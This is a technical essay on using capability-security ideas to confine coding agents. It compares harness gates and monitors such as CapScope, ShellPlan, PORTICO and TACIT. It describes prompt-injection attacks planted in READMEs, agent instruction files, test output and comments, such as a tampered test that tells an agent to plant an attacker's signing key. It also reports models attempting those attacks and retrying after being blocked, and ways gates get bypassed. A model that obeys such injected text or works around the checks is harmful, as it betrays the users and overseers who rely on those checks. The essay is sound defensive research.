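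Linux capabilities divide up the powers of the administrator's account, according to course notes from the University of Washington. One of them lets a process change the owner of any file. Because the set of powers is fixed, no Linux capability can represent the right to use one particular file. CapScope's permissions also differ from the capabilities in a capability system, since the model still names files as text and the harness checks those names against a table.

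### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for joining a name to the right to use it comes from an accident in about 1977, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts with some details changed. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, offered customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the customer named. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's own folder, where the statistics were stored. The company's billing records were also in that folder.

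The accident took four steps:

1. A customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler could write to files in that folder, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system couldn't determine on whose behalf the compiler was acting. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". Its code for writing debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

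The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler refused every name in its own folder, it would also refuse customers with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared in the folder. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

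Capabilities prevent the accident at step 1. The customer has to supply a reference to the output file, not its name, and has no reference to the billing file. The compiler holds its own reference to the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. It doesn't have to check names, and a customer with access to a file in the compiler's folder can still use that file for output.

A coding agent has the same weakness as the compiler. Bouras and colleagues point out that the harness has the user's privileges while the model chooses the names of the things those privileges act on. An approved `sort` command can therefore overwrite a file named in its arguments.

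Capabilities make this mistake easier to avoid, but a carelessly written program can still make it. Miller and colleagues compare a program that holds several separate rights to a person with a ring of keys. Someone who tries every key until a door opens may use a key meant for another purpose. A program that receives each right as part of a request is less likely to use the wrong one, because each right arrives with the request it is meant for.

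### Why read references can't produce a write

The guarantee depends on three rules:

1. A program can affect something outside itself only through a reference it holds.
2. It holds a reference only if it had it at the start, received it from another program, or created the thing the reference points to.
3. It can make a narrower version of a reference, such as one that allows reading but not writing, but it can't widen or forge one.

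Let *H*<sub>n</sub> be the references a program holds after *n* steps. The rules mean that

*H*<sub>n+1</sub> ⊆ narrow(*H*<sub>n</sub>) ∪ *R*<sub>n</sub> ∪ *C*<sub>n</sub>,

where narrow(*H*<sub>n</sub>) contains the references the program already held and any narrower versions of them, *R*<sub>n</sub> contains those it receives in that step, and *C*<sub>n</sub> contains references to things it creates. Suppose that neither *H*<sub>0</sub> nor any *R*<sub>n</sub> includes a right to change an existing file. Then no later *H*<sub>n</sub> can include one either, so the program never gains the ability to change such a file. Creating a new file on the disk would also require a reference to a folder that allows it.

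The program's arguments don't appear in the formula. An argument is data, and as Miller and Shapiro put it, data "provides only information, not access". A model or an attacker can therefore put any file name, option or script on the command line without giving the program a new right, so nobody has to know what all the program's options do.

The condition on *R*<sub>n</sub> is important because another program could pass along a right to write. In 1984, Boebert argued that capability systems couldn't prevent this. In his example, one program stores its right to write to a segment of memory in that same segment, and a second program, meant only to read the segment, takes the right from there. Miller and colleagues reply that the example works only if the system treats capabilities as ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems keep the two separate, so permission to read data from a segment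 doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it. A program also can't send anything to another program without a reference to it, so two groups of programs with no connection between them can't exchange rights.

A program can also cause a write without gaining the right to make one. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program can do directly, from authority, which includes what it can get other programs to do. If Alice can read a file and sends copies to Bob, Bob has authority to read the file even though he has no permission. Similarly, a program with only read references can change a file if it can get another program to change it. The flaw in nono was of this kind because a sandboxed program could get a service outside the sandbox to run commands. The guarantee therefore holds only if nothing the program can contact will write for it.

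### Capsicum

A Unix program that copies files normally receives two file names as text. Miller and Shapiro point out that it must then be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's authority over files. The shell can instead open the two files itself and pass them, already open, to the program. The program then needs access to only those two files, although on an ordinary system it still has the rest of the account's authority.

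The difference matters for the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program should run with only the privileges its task requires. Miller and colleagues conclude that access-control lists can't support this in practice, because the lists set permissions per account.

A program refers to an open file by a file descriptor, a small number that identifies an entry in a table the kernel keeps for that process. The program can't gain access to another file by inventing a number, because the kernel accepts only numbers that have entries in the table. File descriptors are therefore already close to capabilities.

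In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues turned file descriptors into capabilities with two additions to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. The first is a set of about 60 rights that a program can attach to a descriptor. A new capability made from an old one can have only the same rights or fewer. An ordinary read-only descriptor still lets a program change a file's permissions, but Capsicum can remove that right too. The kernel checks the rights in the function that turns a descriptor's number into an open file, so it checks every operation that uses a descriptor.

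The second addition, capability mode, removes ambient authority. A process in this mode can't use global names, which mean the same thing to every program on the machine. Watson and colleagues list eleven kinds, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. Once a process enters the mode it can't leave, and every process it starts is in the mode too. Without the ban on global names, a program with limited descriptors could still open a file by its path.

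A process in capability mode can still open files by name inside a folder if it holds a descriptor for that folder. Capsicum rejects full paths and any path that goes up to a parent folder. Watson and colleagues chose this rule over a more flexible one that would only ban going above the starting folder. The more flexible rule would be enough for one process with one folder, but two cooperating processes could get outside by moving folders during a lookup.

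Starting a program in this mode is hard even when a process supplies a descriptor for the program file, because that file contains the path of the dynamic loader, which the kernel would normally open by name. Capsicum's support library starts a special version of the loader directly and gives it descriptors for the program and the folders that hold shared libraries.

### A search program with two references

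Suppose a harness offers the model a search tool instead of a shell. The model supplies only the text to look for. The harness opens the project folder and limits the resulting reference to listing and reading. It also creates an output channel, with a reference limited to writing. It then starts the search program in capability mode with these two references and read access to the system libraries the program needs to start.

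This design can be checked against the four premises behind a list of read-only commands.

A capability system doesn't need a gate that reads the command as the shell does, because there is no shell. The harness passes the search text to the program as data. If either the harness or the program misinterprets the text, the search may return the wrong lines, but it can't change a file, because misinterpreting the text doesn't provide a reference that allows changes.

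*An approved program only reads, whatever its arguments.* This assumption can be false without causing harm. If the search text turned on a feature that saves results to a file, the program would have no folder in which to create one. If it turned on a feature that starts a helper, the program couldn't find the helper by its path, and any process it did start would also be in capability mode.

Under a capability system, a search program's surroundings can still change what it does. A settings file in the project might make the program skip some folders, so an attacker could hide a file from the search. An environment variable might name an output file or a different library, but the name alone gives no access, and a hostile library loaded inside the sandbox would have only the references the search program has. The loader needs to run in capability mode too, because otherwise a hostile library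 could run before the limits applied.

*The program can't leave behind anything that later runs with more authority.* It leaves behind only its output. It can't create a script or edit an existing one. It also can't contact a job scheduler by name, and the harness gave it no connection to one.

So the conclusion holds for this program even though two of the premises may be false. A sandbox that makes all files read-only would prevent the same writes. The search program is more limited than a program in that sandbox, because it also can't read the user's keys in another folder or connect to the network, and nobody had to list those restrictions in advance.

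The guarantee covers only the search program. Hostile text in its output can still lead the model to use another tool that can write. For the agent to be read-only, no tool it can call may hold a reference that allows a change, directly or through another program.

### Authority used for the wrong purpose

An agent fixing a bug needs to write to source files, and hostile text can lead it to add a back door to one of them. A capability system allows that write because it uses a reference the agent was meant to have. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

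Narrow references limit the damage, because an agent that can write to only one folder can't put the back door anywhere else. Miller and Shapiro also describe placing a small trusted program between an untrusted one and the resource. Instead of a reference to the source files, the harness could give the agent a reference to a program that stores proposed edits and applies them after someone has reviewed them. That program has to be correct, but it is much easier to check than a language model. The protection would still depend partly on the reviewer, who could miss the back door.

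### Lampson's confinement problem

A program that can't change anything may still give away what it reads. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants to be sure that the service can't pass the data to its owner or anyone else. Lampson calls this the confinement problem and describes three kinds of channel through which the data might escape:

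- **Storage channels** are places that the service can write to and another program can read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, in which the service could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. A service can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can detect the changes in speed.

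Read access is sometimes enough for a storage channel. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service can then signal to an outside program by opening and closing a file, since the outside program can tell when the file is busy. Lampson proposes that the system give the reader its own copy, so that the writer can't tell the file is being read.

To close the other two kinds of channel, legitimate and covert, the caller has to determine everything the service puts into them, and the operating system has to enforce this, if necessary by slowing the service down. Lampson suggests limiting how much data a covert channel can carry as a less demanding option for customers who can accept a small leak. According to slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but that closing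 covert ones seems to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels out of their analysis, so they don't show that a capability system blocks these channels.

The search program has few storage channels, because it can't write files. It could still signal through its use of the processor, but an attacker would need another program on the same machine to receive the signal. Its legitimate channel is a much bigger risk, because a search can return a password stored in the project folder.

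Lampson doesn't count data returned to the caller as a leak, because the caller already has it. That assumption doesn't fit a coding agent well, because the caller of the search program is a model that hostile text can steer. Even if the search program were perfectly confined, the model could still pass the password on. To prevent that, the harness could keep the password out of the folder it opens, or withhold any tool that could send the password to someone else.

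### Taking access back

Miller and colleagues argue that capability systems can revoke access, contrary to what critics have concluded, even though nobody else can remove a capability once a program holds it. They use an arrangement that Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She gives him a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests on to the file, and keeps a second reference that can switch the forwarder off. After she switches it off, Bob still has his reference, but it no longer works, and neither do any copies he has given to other people.

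In a 2015 mailing-list discussion of the paper by Miller and colleagues, Jerry Leichter called it a polemic that answers complaints about capabilities by extending the model. His criticism is partly fair for revocation, because Alice has to set up the forwarder before she gives Bob access. She can't add one to a direct reference he already holds. With an access-control list, she could delete his name at any time. She could also see who has access by looking at the list, whereas copies of a capability may be in many places.

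The problem is smaller for a search tool because the harness starts a new process for each search and can stop it at any time. The process's references disappear when it ends, but no system can take back what the process has already read and returned.

### Programs that expect file names

Most existing programs open files by name, often long after they start, so they would fail in capability mode. Watson and colleagues adapted several programs to find out how much work the changes take.

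The easiest programs to adapt open everything they need at the start. Tcpdump, which displays network traffic, needed only two more lines of code to enter capability mode before it began processing data. It could then no longer look up machine names, because the lookup code opens a settings file the first time it runs. Watson and colleagues fixed this by sending lookups to a separate local service. They also found that tcpdump still had full access to the user's terminal, including key presses, so they removed its right to read from it.

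Watson and colleagues split the compression program gzip into one process that opens files and another that compresses data in a sandbox. This added 409 lines, about 16% of gzip's source code. The new version at first seemed faster than the old one because they had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the sandboxed process. The compiler gave no warning, since the variable for the level existed in both processes.

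Sandboxing Google's Chromium browser with Capsicum took about 100 lines of code, compared with more than 22,000 for its sandbox on Windows. The figure makes Capsicum look easier to adopt than it is, because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes.

Speed was a minor concern. Using a capability instead of an ordinary descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds to simple operations, and the sandbox added 2.37 milliseconds to each run of gzip. Watson and colleagues think the largest problem is the difficulty of programming. Developers have to split a program into communicating parts, decide where to split it, and check that they haven't broken anything.

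Hardy found that systems built on capabilities from the beginning were usually smaller than comparable systems based on access-control lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. But Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Capsicum adds capabilities to an older system despite this risk, so that developers can adapt one program at a time.

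An agent's harness may be able to avoid some of this work. Watson and colleagues discuss Plash, a shell that holds the user's authority, opens the files, and runs each program in a sandbox with only the files it needs. Programs that read from one channel and write to another might need almost no changes. A harness could do the same for searching, sorting and displaying files. Builds and tests would be much harder to handle this way, because they open many files by name and start other programs.

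## Agent gates built on typed commands and scoped permissions

Harness developers can borrow ideas from capability systems without replacing the operating system. They can replace the shell with a few narrow tools, give each agent its own permissions, or have the harness parse commands and run them itself instead of passing text to a shell. Each approach fixes some weaknesses of a command list, but none controls what a program does once it starts.

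### Tools without a shell

A typed tool accepts named arguments of a fixed kind, such as a file path and a range of lines. An agent that has only typed tools for reading and searching can't submit a shell command, so the gate can't misclassify one. The developer has to check a handful of tools, whereas with an allowlist of inspection programs they have to check every option of every program.

The tools still need careful code. For instance, a search tool that runs ripgrep must make sure ripgrep treats the model's query as text to search for and never as options.

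Madatha's control plane, from June 2026, applies this design to agent definitions, the files that give an agent its instructions and tools. It checks each definition and converts it for seven coding products. Every agent belongs to one of five tiers. Agents in the read-only tier can read, list and search files, and can use outside tool servers from an approved list. Agents in the next tier can also write files in declared folders. Only the other three tiers have a shell.

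If a read-only definition lists a shell tool, the conversion fails, so the definition never reaches the user's editor. Madatha tried 15 definitions that listed tools above their tier, and all failed to convert. Madatha points out that these tests don't measure how well the checks work in the field, because they only confirm that the checks catch mistakes deliberately made to trigger them. Someone also has to examine the approved tool servers, since a server can offer tools that write.

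The control plane checks a definition before a session begins, but enforcement after that depends on the harness. According to Madatha, in June 2026 Claude Code enforced an agent's tool list when the session started, but Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro had little or no enforcement at this level. In those four products, a read-only definition was little more than an instruction to the model unless the user set a restriction in the product.

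Removing the shell can make an agent much less useful. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had only typed tools. They also tested a compromise in which the model writes short programs that can only call the typed tools. The average scores on two sets of office tasks were as follows:

| Tasks and model | Typed tools | Programs that call typed tools | Shell |
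|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| Banking, consulting and law, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| Banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

The agents with a shell also processed 19% to 72% less text than those with typed tools, so they usually cost less to run. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell for organisations that can isolate whatever the agent runs, and the restricted programs for those whose rules require a fixed set of tools.

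These results probably overstate how much typed tools would hinder a read-only agent, because many of the tasks involved creating documents or changing records, which such an agent isn't supposed to do. Mak and colleagues also had to write the 60 typed tools for the software-company tasks themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

The closest evidence for coding comes from *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents given only a shell with agents also given typed tools for searching, viewing and editing. Agents attempted to fix each of 65 software bugs ten times. Both groups succeeded about as often overall, but the agents with typed tools succeeded more consistently. With the weakest of the three models, typed tools raised the estimated chance of fixing the same bug nine times in a row from 2.0% to 9.4%. Typed tools therefore seem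 to suit routine reading and editing. But the agents with typed tools still had the shell, so the study doesn't show how well they would have managed without it.

An agent that only answers questions about a project can probably do without a shell, but one that fixes bugs has to run the tests.

### CapScope's permissions for each agent

CapScope, the harness by Bouras and colleagues, keeps the shell but limits what each agent can do with it. It is for systems where a main agent, the orchestrator, passes parts of a task to sub-agents.

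A CapScope permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*). The effect *e* is reading, writing or executing, and *φ* is a test on the arguments of a tool call, such as whether a path is inside a certain folder. A permission covers a call if the call has effect *e* and its arguments pass *φ*. The harness stores the permissions outside the conversation, where the model can't change them.

Three rules determine which permissions an agent has and what it can do with them:

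- **Mint** creates permissions from trusted input. Before any agent reads the project, a separate model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling *D*, the most that any agent in the task can have.
- **Derive** gives a sub-agent its permissions. The orchestrator requests a set *C*, and the harness grants only {*c*′ ∈ *C* : *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}. Here *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that the two permissions have the same kind of effect and that *c*′ is no broader than *c*.
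- **Invoke** checks every tool call. The call runs only if the agent that makes it already has a permission that covers it.

Hostile text in a file can still influence what an agent requests, but only a new Mint can raise the ceiling, for example when the user approves one more permission. The orchestrator's permissions can be narrower than the ceiling, so an orchestrator that can't write files can still let a sub-agent write them.

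Suppose a user asks for a repair to a login module. The orchestrator has one sub-agent, the runner, run the tests and another, the patcher, edit the source code. A tampered test prints a false notice that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to put the new key in a source file. The new key belongs to an attacker. If the runner tries to edit the file, CapScope blocks the edit because the runner has no write permission. A single policy for the whole task couldn't block it, since the patcher must be allowed to edit source files.

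### What 300 runs showed

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. They put hostile instructions in five places: a README, an instruction file for agents, a file describing a skill, a comment in the source code and the output of the tests. They ran each combination of repair and place three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs. All runs used the same model, qwen3.5-flash, and the same division of work between agents.

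| Permissions | Runs with the attacker's effect, of 75 | Successful repairs, of 75 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the account can do | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy that bans familiar dangers | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed policy hardly helped, because the attacks involved ordinary-looking changes inside the project that it didn't ban. CapScope and the policy written for the task each led to 68 repairs, but the attacker's effect occurred in only 3 runs with CapScope's separate permissions, compared with 33 under the task's shared policy. The model still tried to carry out the attack in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the drop came mostly from the permissions rather than the model's own caution.

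In all three remaining cases, the hostile text was in the instruction file for agents. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for such failures. A permission can be wider than a subtask needs, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file. Hostile text can also affect how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that a sub-agent receives a permission the attacker wants. Either way, the attacker still can't go beyond the ceiling. However, the ceiling depends on a model that reads file names, and the tests didn't include hostile text in file names.

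CapScope's main drawback was slower runs. The average run took more than twice as long as with no restrictions, although five runs that hit the 900-second limit raised the average, and the median was 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from agents that kept trying after a refusal. In 27 of the 34 runs in which the model attempted the attack, it tried repeatedly. A user watching could have stopped these attempts.

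Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner worked out the right edit but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The last three passed their tests but ran out of time. The study covered only five small tasks and one model, so it can't show how often a larger job would need a permission that the prediction had left out.

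### A monitor that checks names

Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a "reference monitor rather than an object-capability system". A reference monitor checks every request against a policy before the request takes effect. The model still names files and commands as text, so the harness has to resolve that text to actual files and commands.

File paths are fairly easy to check. CapScope follows links and removes any steps up to a parent folder before it compares a path with the permitted one. Commands are harder to check, and CapScope shares some of the weaknesses of command allowlists. It refuses nested commands, splits joined ones and compares the opening words of each part with its list. This is stricter than many shipped gates, but permission to run a program still covers whatever arguments follow. CapScope also drops redirections before the check and leaves them to a sandbox,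 so an agent without write permission can still write files unless a sandbox blocks it.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that comes a little closer to capabilities. To read or change a file, the agent must use a handle, an identifier that works only for that file, that kind of access and that part of the task. A written contract lists which handles the agent can request. PORTICO cancels the handle when a trusted event occurs, such as the tests passing.

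Expiry addresses a risk in CapScope, whose sub-agents keep their permissions until their sessions end. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to use a permission after the reason for it had ended, while an otherwise identical system without expiry allowed all ten. The tests confirm that expiry works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission. PORTICO also needs someone to write the contract, and it allows too much if the contract does. Like CapScope, it is a reference monitor that relies on every tool call passing through it and on a separate sandbox.

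TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is much nearer to a true capability system. The agent writes small Scala programs instead of shell commands. A capability is a value in the program, and the compiler rejects any program that uses one it doesn't have. If the harness gives a program access to a folder for one block of code, the compiler also rejects code that would keep the access after the block ends.

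TACIT can also protect secrets, which CapScope doesn't attempt. It puts the contents of a protected file in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process them only with functions that have no outside effects. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the wrapper, secrets appeared in 2 trials with one model and 11 with the other.

The model MiniMax M2.5 solved slightly fewer problems on a standard bug-fixing test when it wrote Scala with TACIT (41.7%) than when it used ordinary tools (43.3%). But fixing bugs requires outside programs such as Git and test runners, and the compiler can't check what those do. For these programs, TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands, so Odersky and colleagues advise adding a sandbox where security is critical.

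### ShellPlan runs the plan it checked

Models write shell commands fluently, and ShellPlan lets them go on doing so. Li's gate reads a command once and then runs its own reading of it:

1. It parses the string as a small, strict subset of Bash. If the string contains anything else, ShellPlan refers it to the user.
2. It builds a plan, a tree of simple commands joined in the ways Bash allows. Each simple command has the form ⟨*A*, *w*<sub>0</sub> *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>n</sub>, *R*⟩, where *A* contains any variables set for that command, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the program, the other *w*s are its arguments, and *R* lists the redirections.
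3. It checks the plan. The policy has to permit each program, and the options and number of file names have to fit the program's specification. Under a read-only policy, output can go only to the null device, which discards it.
4. It replaces variables and wildcards with their values and checks the resulting words again. This catches a file name that a program would treat as a forbidden option.
5. It asks the operating system to start each program directly with those words.

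Li proves two theorems about this design. The first is called single interpretation. If ShellPlan can't compile a string *s*, or the policy rejects the plan, ShellPlan runs none of the commands in *s* and opens none of the files in its redirections. If the policy accepts the plan, no part of *s* reaches a shell, and every process ShellPlan starts directly is either a command from the plan that has passed the checks or one of a few fixed checking commands, such as one that reads Git's settings.

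The second theorem, effect containment, applies when every program in the plan has a specification. In that case, the only processes that start are the plan's commands, the checking commands and any helpers that trusted configuration calls for. Apart from what those helpers write, the only files that change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files from `sort`, and Git's index when Git refreshes it.

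Effect containment rests on two assumptions:

- **The surroundings are trustworthy.** As in Li's tests of shipped gates, the attacker controls only the text that the agent reads and the files in the project.
- **Programs follow their specifications.** When a program receives only permitted arguments, it interprets them as its specification does, writes no files apart from the exceptions above, and starts no other program unless trusted configuration tells it to.

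Single interpretation settles the first premise behind read-only lists, since the command now runs as the gate interpreted it. Effect containment still assumes the second premise, but for a much smaller set of arguments. This is an improvement because people can test 20 specifications but can't test every possible use of 20 programs. The theorem's guarantee still depends on the accuracy of those specifications, and trusting inherited variables and settings leaves part of the third premise open too.

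A proof about a design also doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. Li's first two rounds of auditing ShellPlan found 33 underlying faults, 14 of which affected security. In the third round, Li tried 21 working attacks under the read-only policies, and none succeeded. Li found one remaining gap in a mode that lets commands write to the project, where ShellPlan failed to recognise an unusual form of Git's records.

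### No successful attacks, fewer finished tasks

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases in Li's six test sets. Those sets include the syntax and inspection-program cases, and every shipped gate failed some of these. A gate that refused every command would get the same score, so the result means little without a measure of how much useful work ShellPlan allows.

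Li measured both in a separate experiment with ten models. Each model attempted nine tasks that contained an attack and ten harmless ones. Nobody was there to approve commands, so referring a command for approval had the same effect as refusing it.

| Gate | Successful attacks, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Typical checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2 ms |
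| A second model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 ms |

No attack succeeded in 90 runs, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. ShellPlan did better than the judging model against attacks and was thousands of times faster, but agents finished fewer tasks with it.

Most of the lost tasks came from smaller models. The six strongest models completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without it. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with it and 33 without it. After a refusal, a strong model usually found another way to write the command, while a small one often got stuck. Four of the ten harmless tasks called for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the loss in ordinary work may be smaller than the overall drop from 93 completed tasks to 74.

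Results on recorded sessions varied even more. ShellPlan admitted 343 of the 456 reading steps in sessions from a common test of bug fixing, slightly more than Codex did. In sessions from the agent OpenHands, it admitted none of the 108 reading steps. OpenHands began every command by changing to the project folder, and ShellPlan refers every change of folder for approval because it doesn't track where later commands will run. A harness that set the folder itself would avoid the problem, and Li suggests making ShellPlan track the folder. Without either change, a team that used ShellPlan with OpenHands would have to approve every command.

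Running commands without Bash can also produce wrong output. ShellPlan produced exactly what Bash would have for all 343 commands that Li compared in the bug-fixing sessions. But in a larger collection of shell commands, ShellPlan gave one nested command an empty input, so the outer command printed an incomplete line. This changed no files, but an agent could draw the wrong conclusion from such output.

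ShellPlan is mainly a gate for reading. Even under a policy that allowed commands to write to the project, it admitted only 2 of 20 ordinary changes to project files. An agent that edits code would need a separate editing tool.

### Information that a gate doesn't have

Even a perfect reading of a command misses things that affect what it does. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) studies a gate that never handles shell text. A separate component first turns each command into a typed action, which records what the command does, which files it affects once any links are followed, and which part of the disk those files are in. If the command gives a program's full path, the action also includes a digest of the program file. The gate then applies its rules to the action.

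The gate made the right decision in all 61 cases of a fixed test, in two rounds. Jing also ran 65 test scripts with and without it. Twenty-five scripts had an effect that the policy forbids when run without the gate, and none did with it. All eight harmless scripts still ran with the gate. Jing wrote both the rules and the cases, so the cases may omit the same problems that the rules do.

Four kinds of information were beyond the gate:

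- **Earlier statements.** The gate judges each statement in a sequence separately. If one statement changes where the shell looks for programs, the gate doesn't take that into account when it judges the next.
- **Names without a location.** A bare program name doesn't tell the gate which file on the disk will run.
- **Effects outside the file system.** A network request affects no local file, so the gate has no target to judge.
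- **What a program really is.** The digest can reveal a renamed copy of a known program, but only if someone maintains a list of known programs.

ShellPlan avoids some of these problems by referring commands that change folder and by looking up each program's location before starting it. It can do this because it runs the commands itself.

A gate can allow a dangerous command if it treats missing information as evidence of safety. In an early version of Jing's system, a command that failed to parse produced an empty list of files, so the gate did not refuse it. Jing fixed this by making the gate refuse any command that failed to parse. Later, Jing relaxed a rule that had referred every action without a file target to the user. Nobody had noticed that the rule was also catching actions whose targets the system had failed to extract, and after the change one such action, a recursive deletion,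 got through.

Jing's study also gives a reason to keep a gate even when a sandbox is available. Jing wrote the same policy for AppArmor, a Linux security module, and ran the 65 scripts again. Eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred, partly because a rule that lets a program write in a folder also lets it destroy the folder's contents. A gate that receives the action as a deletion can refuse it and still allow ordinary edits.

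### When the project's own code runs

The three approaches ask people to trust different things.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it trusts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed read and search tools | The agent can't submit a command | The tools' code, and the harness's enforcement of the tool list | Any work that needs another program |
| CapScope | No tool call runs unless the calling agent has a permission that covers it | The checks on paths and commands, and the prediction made before the task | Slower runs, and blocked work when the prediction is too narrow |
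| ShellPlan | Only the checked plan runs, and specified programs write only permitted files | The specifications, the installed programs and the user's own settings | Unsupported syntax and programs, especially with smaller models |

None of these guarantees covers the project's own code. In the CapScope example, the runner has no permission to edit source files, but the test code it starts can edit them if the user's account can. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that a sandbox remains necessary. ShellPlan's effect containment theorem excludes test runners and build tools for the same reason. An agent with typed tools has the same problem if one of its tools runs the tests.

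A sandbox also works better if it matches the agent's permissions. The harness could run the runner's tests in a sandbox where the source files are read-only, and let only the patcher's editing tool change them. The operating system would then enforce the same division that CapScope enforces for tool calls. Tests that need to write caches or temporary files could use a separate writable folder.

Adding a gate can accidentally take commands out of an existing sandbox. Li connected ShellPlan to unmodified Codex as an external tool server and turned off Codex's own shell. ShellPlan stopped all five read-only attacks that had succeeded when Codex ran without it. But its commands ran outside Codex's sandbox, so Li relied on a separate low-privilege account to limit them. A team that copies this arrangement has to confine the tool server itself, or a permitted test run will have all of the server's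 access.
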